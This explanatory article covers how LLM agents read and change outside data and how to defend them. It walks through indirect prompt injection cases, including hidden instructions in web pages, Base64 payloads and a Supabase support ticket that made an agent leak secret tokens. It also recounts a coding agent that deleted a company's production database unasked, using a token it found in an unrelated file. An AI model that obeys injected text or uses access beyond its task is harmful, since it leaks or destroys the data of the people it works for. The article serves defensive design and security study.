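# Separating LLM Agents from the Data They Read and Change

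## How an agent reads and changes outside data

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. On its own it cannot open a mailbox, look up a bank account or send money. An LLM agent is a model connected to software that can do these things. The user gives the agent a task in ordinary language, and the agent works through it in steps, reading and changing data until the task is done. People use agents to write software, administer servers, maintain databases and handle correspondence.

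The orchestrator, which many papers call the harness, is an ordinary program that builds the model's input, runs the operations specified in the model's output and keeps records. Each available operation is a tool, with a name, a plain-language description and a list of the arguments it accepts. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page in the Claude developer documentation, describes a contract in which the model "never runs anything on its own". The model emits a structured request, a program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. The model receives a tool's description and results, but never its code.

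An agent's tools reach data that other people and programs can change while the agent works. This data is called external mutable state, and it includes databases, files, mailboxes, web pages, the agent's stored memory and even the tool descriptions. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's surroundings into local state, which is the files and running processes on its own machine, and remote state, which belongs to an outside service. An orchestrator can copy local files in advance and restore them if something goes wrong, but it can see or change remote state only through the operations the service offers, and many services offer no undo.

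### One pass through the agent loop

An agent works by repeating a short cycle. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the cycle in Anthropic's documentation has the same shape:

1. The orchestrator assembles the input, or context. It joins the developer's standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's request and the history of the conversation so far.
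2. The model processes the context and either writes a final answer or proposes a tool call, giving the tool's name and its arguments.
3. The orchestrator runs the call. It queries the database, writes the file or sends the email.
4. The orchestrator adds the result to the end of the context and queries the model again.

One user request can take hundreds of passes. In Codex, each new input begins with an exact copy of the previous one, which lets the servers reuse earlier computation. So a web page the agent read on its second pass is still in the context on its fiftieth, unless the orchestrator has replaced the history with a shorter version.

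Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Twice Before You Act*, put the cycle into notation:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(m_t, \{d_\kappa\}), \qquad y_{t+1} = \mathrm{Exec}_{\kappa_t}(i_t), \qquad m_{t+1} = f(m_t, a_t, y_{t+1})$$

Here $m_t$ is the agent's memory at step $t$ (the conversation, past actions and past results), $d_\kappa$ is the description of tool $\kappa$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model. The action $a_t$ is either a text reply or a pair $(\kappa_t, i_t)$ of a tool and its input. $\mathrm{Exec}$ runs the tool and returns the result $y_{t+1}$, which $f$ uses to update the agent's memory for the next step.

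The result $y_{t+1}$ goes into $m_{t+1}$, and the next action depends on $m_{t+1}$, so whatever the agent reads can influence what it does next. The action $a_t$ goes straight to $\mathrm{Exec}$, so whatever the model proposes takes effect at once. Each action also depends on the tool descriptions, which can change while the agent is running. Many tools come from servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems, and Bolin notes that such a server can alter its list of tools in the middle of a conversation.

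Existing products reduce the second dependency somewhat. Codex runs shell commands inside a sandbox, a confined area with limited access to files and the network, and it can ask the user for permission before running one. But the sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, so tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. Some tools also run where the developer can't intervene. When a Claude model uses Anthropic's own web search, the loop runs on Anthropic's infrastructure, and the model may search and read several times before the developer's program receives anything. A developer who wants to filter what the model reads has to use a different tool or rely on the provider's filtering.

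### Indirect prompt injection

Reading outside data can be dangerous because an attacker can plant instructions in an email, a web page or a shared document. When the agent fetches that text, the model may follow the instructions as if the user had given them. This attack is called indirect prompt injection because the attacker never addresses the model directly.

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) gave early demonstrations in *Not what you've signed up for*. In one, they hid an instruction in the middle of a full Wikipedia article and attached a second to a particular search query, so that a mock search assistant built on GPT-4 picked up the attack in two stages. In another, they wrote the instruction in Base64, which looks like random characters to a human reader, and the model decoded it and followed it.

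The weakness comes from how the context reaches the model. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, explain that the software flattens the entire conversation into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments on which a model operates. Only special markers distinguish the developer's instructions from a tool's output. The model uses the same mechanism to process an order from the user and a sentence in a stranger's email. Developers can train a model to give the email less weight, but the model will only tend to do so, and an attacker can look for wording that defeats this tendency.

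In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers largely fixed this by sending commands and data to the database separately. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that LLMs have no such distinction, and that detection, special training and marking text as data all try to add one to a technology that lacks it. The post, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, adds that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. It proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its authority on the outsider's behalf. If the model can always be confused, the designer has to use the orchestrator to limit what it can see and do.

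Outside data can mislead an agent even without hidden instructions. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) distinguishes attacks on control flow, which change the tools an agent uses or their order, from attacks on data flow, which put a bad value into an otherwise correct plan. For example, an invoice with the attacker's account number on it can make the agent pay the wrong person while taking exactly the steps the user wanted. A filter that looks for suspicious commands would not detect this attack.

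### The invoice example

An invented example shows where the ordinary loop leaves a company vulnerable. A clerk tells an accounts agent to pay a £4,200 invoice that the supplier Northgate Paper emailed that morning. The agent can use three outside systems: a mailbox, a supplier database and a payment service. The mailbox accepts messages from anyone. The database holds each supplier's bank account number, payment history and invoice statuses, and purchasing staff edit these records all day. The payment service sends money to whatever account number it receives, and nobody can recall a payment after it is sent.

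In the ordinary loop the agent makes four calls:

1. It reads the email, and the full text, whoever wrote it, enters the context.
2. It looks up Northgate's record, and a copy of the account number enters the context, where nothing refreshes it.
3. It calls the payment service with an amount and an account number, and the money leaves.
4. It marks the invoice as paid, writing straight into the live database.

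The first two calls bring in outside data that can influence the model, and the last two let the model take actions that affect the company. Six kinds of failure follow.

- Indirect prompt injection: a line in the email tells the agent that Northgate has changed banks, and the agent pays the attacker.
- Leaked data: a hidden instruction makes the agent reply to the email with the bank details of every other supplier.
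- Stale data: a colleague corrects Northgate's account number just after the lookup, and the agent pays the old number in its context.
- Conflicting updates: a colleague adds a new contact to Northgate's record, and the agent then saves its older copy of the whole record over the top.
- Half-finished work: the payment goes through but the database call fails, so the invoice still looks unpaid and the next run pays it again.
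- Destroyed records: the agent mistakes Northgate's entry for a duplicate and deletes it, with years of payment history.

Only the first two need an attacker, so even a perfect defence against injection would not prevent the other four, which can happen with data that nobody has tampered with. Guo and colleagues give a similar case from data cleaning. An agent updates records in a remote database and writes a local report of what it changed. If someone then restores the local files to an earlier version, the report and the database disagree. Rewinding the agent's conversation does not fix this, because the database update stays in place.

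### The separated design in outline

A separated design puts the orchestrator in control of both dependencies. In a mediated read, the orchestrator fetches Northgate's email and decides which parts of it, if any, the model sees. The planner, the model call that decides which tools to use and in what order, works from the clerk's request without seeing the email. A proposed payment goes through a separate write path with its own credentials. It waits in staging, where it has no outside effect, until a check has compared the account number with the one on file. Before the database changes, the orchestrator saves enough information to restore it to a known state. Nobody can recall the payment once it is sent, so the orchestrator can then only start a compensating action, such as a refund request. In the notation above, $f$ no longer copies $y_{t+1}$ straight into the planner's memory, and a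 check runs between $a_t$ and $\mathrm{Exec}$.

Some commercial blueprints already include pieces of this. Google Cloud publishes a reference architecture for business agents in which MCP servers form an "anti-corruption layer" between the agent and the company's databases and applications. Each server presents one backend as a standard set of tools. The stated purpose is mainly maintenance, since engineers can replace a backend without rewriting the agent. The document also recommends human approval and traffic inspection. A layer in the middle is a convenient place to put controls, but both dependencies remain if it only relays each record to the model and each request to the database.

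### AgentDojo and its two measures

Researchers commonly test their defences for agents on AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated workplaces that an agent can damage without harming anyone. Each workplace stores its data as objects that tools can read and change. The simulated office, for instance, has an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive full of made-up content.

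In AgentDojo, a user task is a request in plain language and a short program that checks whether the agent fulfilled it. The program examines the agent's answer and the state of the environment before and after the run. An injection task is an attacker's goal with its own check. AgentDojo uses fixed checks rather than an LLM judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. To test an attack, AgentDojo puts the attack text where an outsider could plausibly have written it, such as the body of an email, and the agent reads it in a tool's output.

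AgentDojo version 1.2.2, which Girrens and Wang used, has 97 user tasks in four suites. It pairs each user task with every attacker goal in the same suite, which gives 949 attacked runs.

| Suite | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Attacked runs | Example of a user task | Example of an attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 14 | 560 | Count today's appointments | Email a security code to the attacker |
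| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 | Invite a colleague whose address is on her website | Send someone a phishing link |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | Book the cheapest top-rated hotel in London | Book the most expensive hotel in Paris |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | Pay the bill in a text file | Send as much money as possible to the attacker |

The banking task in the table is close to the Northgate case. Older papers report 629 attacked runs because the first version of AgentDojo had only six attacker goals in the Workspace suite. *AgentDojo Inspect*, an adapted version in the US government's data catalogue, added Workspace attacks that steal data in bulk, and AgentDojo's maintainers later merged these into the main version. Percentages of 629 runs therefore cover a different mix of attacks from percentages of 949 runs.

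The two most important measures are utility and attack success rate. Utility is the share of test tasks that an agent completes correctly, and researchers usually report it both with and without attacks. Attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker achieves their goal. The two are not opposites because, as *SecOPD* (2026) points out, one run can count towards both, as when an agent pays both the right bill and the attacker, and an agent that does nothing scores zero on each. Definitions vary a little. Debenedetti and colleagues, for example, count a task as solved under attack only if the run has no harmful side effects.

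An experiment in *CT0* (2026), a paper on a model for cybersecurity, shows why a reader needs to know both how often attacks succeed and how many tasks the agent completes. It used 32 AgentDojo tasks with two fixed attacks each, for 64 attacked runs. Without a guard, 16 of the 64 attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 23 of the 32 tasks when not under attack. One guard cut successful attacks to 4 but also cut completed tasks to 13. With a second guard, 2 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 tasks. A fixed pattern-matching filter stopped every attack, but the agent completed its task in only 18 of the 64 attacked runs, compared with 42 without a guard.

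Attacks can also fail because the model is incompetent. When Debenedetti and colleagues ran the first version in 2024, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, because weak models often failed at the attacker's task even when they tried to follow the injected instructions.

The figure also depends on the attack. The standard attacks in AgentDojo use fixed wording, and its designers warned that a defence can easily stop one known attack and fail against an attacker who adapts. Hofer and colleagues tested an adaptive attack on 80 pairs of tasks, using one LLM to keep rewriting the injection until the target followed it. The attack succeeded in 45.2% of runs against Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The rate against OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 was about 5%, but when the attacker made four independent attempts per case, at least one succeeded in 30% of cases. The 30% figure is more relevant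 to a mailbox that anyone can write to, because sending another email costs nothing.

AgentDojo has gaps that limit where its results apply. *AgentDyn* (2026) reports that the average task takes only three steps, although a few need as many as 18 tool calls, so the suite tests little of how agents handle long jobs. The agent starts each task afresh, so an injection cannot stay in memory and act the next day. AgentDojo can measure injection and the leaks and payments it causes, but only the agent edits the data during a run, so there is no test in which a colleague corrects Northgate's account number between the lookup and the payment.

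## Separate credentials for reading and writing

The simplest way to separate an agent from outside data is to give it fewer powers over that data. Databases and online services already limit what a program may do according to the credential it presents, such as a password or an access token (a secret string, unrelated to the word fragments that a model processes). If the credential an agent uses for lookups does not permit changes, the service will reject any change attempted with it, no matter what text has reached the model. This is an application of least privilege, the principle that each program should get only the powers its job requires.

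A line in the prompt such as "never delete data" is much weaker than a permission check, because the model usually but not always follows it. The permission check runs outside the model, in software that does not interpret the emails and web pages the agent reads.

### Limits that a data store can enforce

Most business databases keep data in tables of rows and columns, and an administrator gives each person or program that connects a role with certain permissions. Databases and hosting services commonly offer these limits:

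- A read-only role can run queries but can't add, change or delete rows.
- Row-level security attaches a condition to a table, and the database applies it to every query from a given role. A customer who asks for all support tickets gets only her own.
- A restricted view is a saved query that behaves like a table. The administrator can open the view to a role and keep the underlying table closed, which hides columns such as a supplier's payment history.
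- An environment-limited token works on only one copy of a system. Software companies usually run a production environment, which serves real customers, and separate copies for testing. The live system rejects a token for a test copy.

These limits work best together. A read-only role can't destroy records, but it can read everything in the tables open to it, so row-level security and views have to narrow that down. A token for one environment does nothing to prevent damage inside that environment. Changes then go to a separate component with its own identity. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, two commands are enough to set up a simple version for the invoice example:

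```sql
GRANT SELECT (supplier_id, name, account_number) ON suppliers TO invoice_reader;
GRANT SELECT (invoice_id), UPDATE (status) ON invoices TO invoice_writer;
```

The first lets the reading role read three columns of the supplier table. The second lets the writing role find an invoice by its number and change its status. Neither role can delete anything, because an ordinary PostgreSQL role has no privileges on a table until someone grants them.

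A separate identity also helps people reconstruct what happened. If an agent borrows a developer's credential, the database's logs record the agent's changes as the developer's. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point argues that an agent needs its own account, minimal permissions and audit trail.

The database itself should enforce the limit, not only the program that connects to it. Anthropic's reference MCP server for PostgreSQL, since archived, gave agents read-only access, but Datadog Security Labs found a vulnerability that allowed arbitrary SQL statements (database commands). If the database role used by such a server has no permission to write, the database still rejects changes when the server's own check fails.

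### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, the date that Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, an AI coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept the database with a cloud provider called Railway, on a volume, which is a unit of disk storage. The company's founder describes the sequence in a post from the following day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*):

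1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, which here means a test copy of the system and has nothing to do with holding back proposed changes. It ran into a credential mismatch.
2. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of its services.
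4. It sent one `volumeDelete` request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway commands. The token was valid, so Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.

Crane writes that the deletion took nine seconds. He says Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they disappeared too, and the newest copy he could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of these customers. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

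When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and had not checked whether other environments shared the volume's identifier. A model's explanation of an earlier action is newly generated text, not a record of the computation that produced the action, so this account is plausible but unproven, although press reports called it a confession. The agent also quoted a rule from its instructions against destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, but the rule's wording did not cover the deletion, which was a web request. Crane concludes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing", and that the limits have to be in the API and the token system.

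Railway's own account comes from its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, lists four kinds of access:

- An account token covers everything the user can reach.
- A workspace token covers one team's workspace.
- A project token covers one project, and the user can narrow it to one environment.
- OAuth, a standard for letting outside applications act for a user, gives an application only the permissions the user has approved.

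The token in the file was an account token, the broadest kind. Crane had complained that Railway had no scoped tokens and that every token was "effectively root", with unrestricted access. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed but conceded that the token creation steps did not make the choice obvious.

A token for the test environment alone would have prevented the deletion. That may not have been possible, because the token was meant for managing domains, which would have required access to production if the domains belonged to the live service. In that case, PocketOS would have needed a token that could change domains and do nothing else. The account, workspace and project tokens in Abdelwahab's list differ only in where they work, not in what they can do there.

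### What Railway changed, and what remains disputed

Railway's website already gave customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but its API did not. Another customer lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window covered only the website.

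Railway then gave both routes the same protection. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announces that volumes deleted through the API also remain recoverable for 48 hours. According to a reply from Railway's support bot in the thread *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, the data stays in place but the volume is frozen, and Railway emails the workspace's administrators a link that cancels the deletion. An agent with only the API token would not receive that link. Abdelwahab says Railway also delays deleting the volume's backups.

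The 48 hours help only if someone notices in time, and they do not prevent the outage while the volume is frozen. They also leave broad tokens as powerful as before for every other operation. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a forum thread sungkhum started about the incident, another customer asked for scoped keys.

Abdelwahab recommends that agents connect through Railway's remote MCP server, where the user signs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may reach. The server's tokens are short-lived and aren't stored in a file, which would have removed the third step of the PocketOS sequence. An agent can still misuse the server's predefined tools, just as the PocketOS agent misused a standard operation with a valid token. Abdelwahab therefore goes too far in claiming that the fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

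Accounts of the incident differ on three points:

- The task. Crane writes that the agent met the credential mismatch during other routine work. The Zambian Observer's *AI Coding Agent Wipes Startup’s Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that fixing the mismatch was the task. Crane's account is first-hand, and the newspaper lists his post as its source. In both versions, the agent chose the deletion itself.
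- The recovered data. Crane wrote his post before any recovery. On 27 April he announced that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) described the recovery as "apparently in full". Abdelwahab also writes that the customer has all its data. Techzine reported that data from the past few months could not be fully recovered, but its article follows Crane's first account and does not mention the later recovery. Full recovery is therefore more likely, though the evidence for it is the word of Railway and its customer.
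- The backups. Crane believed that they had gone with the volume. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made them look unavailable on the website, and that Railway also keeps disaster copies at another site. He does not explain which copy Railway used.

Whichever account of the backups is right, PocketOS could not by itself restore any copy less than three months old. A backup protects against a mistaken deletion only if the credential that deletes the original can't also delete the backup.

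### The Supabase demonstration

No attacker was involved at PocketOS, but a demonstration from mid-2025 shows what an outsider can do with an agent that has too much access. The security firm General Analysis built it on Supabase, which provides PostgreSQL databases and publishes an MCP server for them. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes the attack. Two months later, Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) stated that no customer had reported a leak through MCP.

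The test used a help desk whose database had three roles, which Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* sets out. Customers filed tickets through a public form, in a role that row-level security restricted to creating their own tickets and messages. Support staff had a role that could read and answer tickets but could not open sensitive tables. A developer used Cursor with a key called `service_role`, which is exempt from row-level security. The attack went as follows:

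1. The attacker filed a support ticket with instructions for the coding agent. They directed it to read a private table named `integration_tokens` and post the contents as a new message in the ticket.
2. The developer asked Cursor to list the latest support tickets.
3. The agent queried the database, and the text of the ticket entered its context.
4. The agent followed the instructions and read the private table.
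5. It added a message with the secrets to the ticket, where the attacker could read them.

The database allowed all of these operations. Supabase objects that its MCP server does not bypass row-level security, while Willison writes that `service_role` does. Both are accurate because the database enforced its rules, which exempt that role. The attacker had no access to the private table but got the secrets by steering an agent that had access, which is the confused deputy problem from the previous section.

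Willison had described the general pattern a few weeks earlier. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Willison names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

- The agent has access to private data.
- It is exposed to untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker can control.
- It can communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out.

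Most such attacks rely on a user combining tools from several MCP servers. The Supabase server met all three conditions by itself, since the same database held the secrets, the stranger's ticket and a place where the stranger could read a reply. A designer can prevent this kind of attack by removing any one condition. Supabase's post restates the conditions as a model that interprets natural language, the freedom to call tools, and access to sensitive data. That version leaves out the hostile text and fits almost any database agent, so it is less useful for deciding what to remove.

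The three conditions describe data theft, but an agent that doesn't meet all three can still do damage. PocketOS lost its database even though no hostile text was involved and no data left the company.

Supabase wrapped query results in warnings that the model should not follow commands in the results, tested this on weaker models, and experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous content. It concedes in its post that these measures reduced the risk without eliminating it, and gives no figures. It also offers a read-only mode, a mode that restricts the agent to one project, and settings that switch off groups of tools. It tells users to keep manual approval on for every tool call, but warns that they will tire of it.

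The company's main advice is never to connect an agent directly to production data, and to use development databases or anonymised copies instead. This suits a programmer building an application, because it keeps private data out of the agent's reach, but it doesn't help a company that wants an agent to answer real tickets or pay real invoices.

### What read-only access would have stopped

Willison notes that read-only mode would have removed the attacker's way of getting data out of the database. The first four steps of the demonstration would still happen, but the database would reject the fifth, which writes the secrets to the ticket.

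But the secrets are already in the context of a model that is following an attacker's instructions. If Cursor can also open a web page, send a message or publish code, the attacker can use the ticket to tell it to send the secrets that way instead. Supabase calls prompt injection the "number one concern" even in read-only mode.

Other demonstrations have used similar routes. Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* includes an attack by the firm PromptArmor on Antigravity, Google's AI coding tool. PromptArmor hid instructions in tiny type on a web page that looked like a technical guide. Google's Gemini model collected credentials and code from the user's workspace and sent them out by having a browser agent visit a malicious site. The attack did not need to write to a database. Willison (2025) also reports that Zenity Labs demonstrated an attack on Cursor that used hostile tickets,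 like the Supabase attack, but sent them through Jira, a work-tracking program that companies often connect to their support email.

The support staff's role would have protected the secrets better than read-only mode. If Cursor had connected with that role, the database would have rejected the fourth step, so the agent would have had no secrets to send by any route.

| Credential the agent uses | Reads the hostile ticket | Reads the private table | Posts secrets in the ticket | Could send secrets through another tool |
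|---|---|---|---|---|
| `service_role` key | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same key in read-only mode | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Support staff's role | Yes | No | No, it has none | No, it has none |

In this case, restricting what the agent could read would have achieved more than forbidding it to write. With the narrower role, however, the developer could no longer use the agent to repair other tables, and other customers' tickets would still be exposed because the support role can read them all.

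### Reads that have effects

A read-only role works in a database because the database defines fairly precisely what counts as a change. Many of an agent's other tools have no such definition, and their names can mislead. A tool called "check stock" may place a ten-minute hold on the item, so an agent that compares prices at twenty shops places holds at all of them. Opening an email can mark it as read, and the colleague who was supposed to answer it may then miss it. Following a link can confirm a subscription or use up a single-use link. Even in PostgreSQL, an ordinary query can call a stored function that changes rows, and if the function runs with its owner's privileges, a role with no write permission can change rows by calling it.

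A web request can leak data even when the agent uses it only to read a page. To fetch a page, a program sends the page's address to the server that hosts it, and the program can put almost any text in that address. An attacker who runs a website can plant an instruction telling the agent to visit the site with a stolen password at the end of the address. The visit changes nothing on the company's side, but the server records the address, and the attacker reads the password from the log.

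The notation from the previous section makes the distinction precise. Let $s_t$ be the part of the service's state that other people rely on. A tool call then produces both a result and a new state:

$$(y_{t+1}, s_{t+1}) = \mathrm{Exec}_{\kappa_t}(i_t, s_t)$$

The call is a pure read if $s_{t+1} = s_t$ and everyone who can observe the input $i_t$ is allowed to know what it contains. A stock check that places a hold fails the first condition, and a web request with a password in the address fails the second. An ordinary lookup in the company's own database usually meets both.

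A designer who wants separate credentials therefore has to sort the tools by their effects, using the service's documentation or a test account. Tools that break either condition need the same controls as writes. The designer can also limit web requests to a list of approved sites, but an attacker may still be able to open an account on one of them and receive the data there. Labels that record where a value came from let the orchestrator decide for each request whether its contents may be sent, as a later section explains.

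### Credentials for the invoice agent

In the ordinary loop, the accounts agent might use the clerk's own login for everything. A company that applied least privilege could divide the job among four components, each with its own credential:

| Component | What its credential allows | What it does not allow |
|---|---|---|
| Mail reader | Reading messages in the invoices folder | Sending or deleting mail, opening other folders |
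| Supplier lookup | Reading Northgate's name and account number | Reading other suppliers or payment history, changing anything |
| Payment writer | Paying approved accounts, up to £5,000 at a time | Adding an approved account, paying more |
| Status writer | Changing the status of an invoice | Editing supplier records, deleting anything |

The orchestrator keeps these credentials out of the model's context and out of any file the agent can open. At PocketOS, the agent used a token that nobody had given it for the task. If the accounts agent can search the clerk's computer, it can find and use any password or token stored there.

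For the supplier lookup, the orchestrator should take the supplier's identity from the clerk's request, because an email can name any supplier. A row-level security rule can then compare each row with a supplier number that the orchestrator has set for the session. But an ordinary PostgreSQL role can change a custom session setting, so a model that can write its own SQL could switch to another supplier. The orchestrator avoids this by running a fixed query and never passing the model's SQL to the database.

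These credentials help with four of the six failures. If a line in the email gives the attacker's account number, the payment service rejects the payment because that account is not on the approved list. The agent can't leak other suppliers' bank details because it can't read them, and it has no permission to reply to the email. No component can delete Northgate's record. The status writer can't overwrite a colleague's edit with an old copy of the whole supplier record, although two programs that change the same invoice status can still conflict.

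Separate credentials don't solve the problems of stale data and half-finished work. The payment service still accepts an outdated account number that is on the approved list, and it accepts a second payment of the same invoice because each payment is within the limit.

The restrictions also block some legitimate work. When Northgate really does change banks, the agent can't pay the invoice until someone with authority over the approved list has checked the new account and added it. The company also has to issue, renew and monitor four credentials instead of one.

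An attacker who is already an approved supplier can bypass all of these controls. He emails a false invoice for £4,900 with a hidden instruction to pay it first. The planner reads the instruction and proposes the payment, and the payment service accepts it because the account is approved and the amount is under the limit. The credential shows that the payment writer is allowed to make the payment, but not that the clerk asked for it.

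## Planning without seeing the data that is read

The false £4,900 invoice gets paid because the planner reads the email that contains it. A planner can avoid this by writing out every step before anything opens the mailbox. It can do so because instructions often refer to data without containing it. For example, a programmer can write `total = price * quantity` without knowing either value. The planner likewise uses names for the data in its plan, and the orchestrator fills in the real values as the plan runs.

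In the ordinary loop, the model chooses each action $a_t$ from a memory that contains every earlier result. Here it produces a plan $P$ once, from the user's request $u$ and the tool descriptions $d_\kappa$, and the plan then determines every action:

$$P \sim \pi_\theta(u, \{d_\kappa\}), \qquad a_t = P(y_1, \ldots, y_t)$$

The results $y_1, \ldots, y_t$ supply values and can decide between alternatives in $P$, but they can't add an action that $P$ lacks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) calls this control-flow integrity, a term from software security. An agent has it if its tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Tool descriptions count as trusted here, an assumption questioned in a later section.

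### Six design patterns

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build an agent on this principle or a related one. The patterns are based on the rule that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can reliably meet this rule, so each pattern limits what the agent can do.

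| Pattern | What the model may read | What it may decide | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The user's request, but no results | Which action to take from a fixed list | Any task that requires the model to look at a result |
| Plan-then-execute | The request first, and results once the plan is fixed | The list of calls, and later what goes into them | Adding or changing a step after seeing a result |
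| Map-reduce | One document per model call | A short answer in a fixed format about that document | Free-text comparison of several documents |
| Dual LLM | The planner reads the request, and a second model reads untrusted text | The planner decides the calls, and the second model produces values | A planner that can react to what the text says |
| Code-then-execute | The request | A whole program, including calls to models that read untrusted text | Steps that the program did not foresee |
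| Context-minimization | The request first, then the result without the request | A query, then the wording of the answer | Answers that refer back to details of the request |

An action-selector agent is the safest and the least capable. For example, when a customer asks a help desk how to change her password, the model picks "refer the user to the settings panel" from the developer's list. Hostile data can't influence the model because the results of its actions never return to it. But the developer has to foresee every useful action. An assistant that organises a user's files would therefore lose most of the benefit of a model that can judge which documents concern tax.

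Plan-then-execute is more permissive, but the agent still commits to its tool calls before it reads any data. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, the agent commits to one calendar lookup and one email to the boss's address. A hidden instruction in a calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, but it can change the body of the email. Attackers can exploit even commands that look harmless. If the file assistant commits only to finding and moving files, an injection could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

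Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) give a practical guide to this pattern in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*. They separate the planner from an executor, which carries out one step at a time and can be a cheaper model or ordinary code. They argue that this saves money on long tasks because the expensive model may run only once. They also recommend giving the executor only the tool its current step needs, so that an injection can't make it send an email during a calculation. If a step fails, they suggest letting the planner revise the plan. This weakens the protection if the planner reads the failed tool's output, because an attacker can then trigger an error and put instructions in the error message.

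Map-reduce is named after a method of dividing large computations among many machines. Suppose a user wants an agent to find this month's invoices in a folder and email them to the accounts department. With map-reduce, a separate model call reads each file and answers only yes or no, and another component gathers the matching files. An attacker can get a hostile file counted as an invoice, but can't use it to affect how any other file is treated. The attacker could have achieved the same result by writing a fake invoice. Similarly, a job applicant can inflate his own score but can't lower a rival's.

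Context-minimization protects against instructions in the user's own prompt, which the user may have written on purpose or pasted from a hostile website. For example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tells it to offer a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query. The software then deletes the request, and the model writes its reply from the offers in the database.

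Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten kinds of agent, but they support their judgements with arguments rather than measurements. Some of the losses in usefulness they describe are severe. An agent that answers questions from a database can let ordinary code process the rows, but the model then can't tell whether the rows answer the question. For a programming agent, the safest design they consider converts outside code and documentation into a strictly formatted list of functions, whose names might be limited to 30 characters. The agent doesn't see the explanations and examples that programmers usually need when they use unfamiliar code.

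### Two models and a set of handles

The two-model design comes from Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. It has a privileged model, which is the planner, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text but can't call tools. The orchestrator, which Willison calls the controller, passes data between them. To summarise a user's latest email, the system works as follows:

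1. The orchestrator gives the user's request to the planner.
2. The planner asks for the latest email and names the result `$VAR1`.
3. The orchestrator fetches the email and stores it under that name, without showing it to the planner.
4. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarise `$VAR1`.
5. The orchestrator inserts the email into the quarantined model's prompt, stores the summary as `$VAR2` and tells the planner that the step is complete.
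6. The planner asks for a message to the user that contains `$VAR2`, and the orchestrator displays it with the summary filled in.

`$VAR1` and `$VAR2` are handles. The planner can pass them to tools and to the quarantined model, but it can't read their contents. Willison allows one exception, for when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories. The orchestrator can then check that the answer is one of them and show it to the planner. Free text must never reach the planner, because a summary of a hostile email can repeat the hostile instruction in different words.

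Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes software more complicated, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text through to the planner defeats the whole design. The user also reads the quarantined model's summary, so a hostile email can make that model write one that tricks the user into pasting encoded private data into the attacker's website. If the user pastes hostile text into a request, the planner treats it as trusted.

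Google DeepMind developed the idea further in 2025 with a system called CaMeL. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's architecture. The planner writes a complete program in a restricted form of Python instead of requesting one action at a time. An interpreter in the orchestrator runs the program, calls the tools and stores each result as a variable. The program can call the quarantined model like any other function.

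The example program reads the messages in a chat channel, uses the quarantined model to find Bob's email address in them, and sends "Meeting at 3pm" to that address. The second step requires the answer to have the type `EmailAddress`. This keeps a paragraph of instructions out of the variable, but it doesn't keep out the attacker's address, which is also a valid email address.

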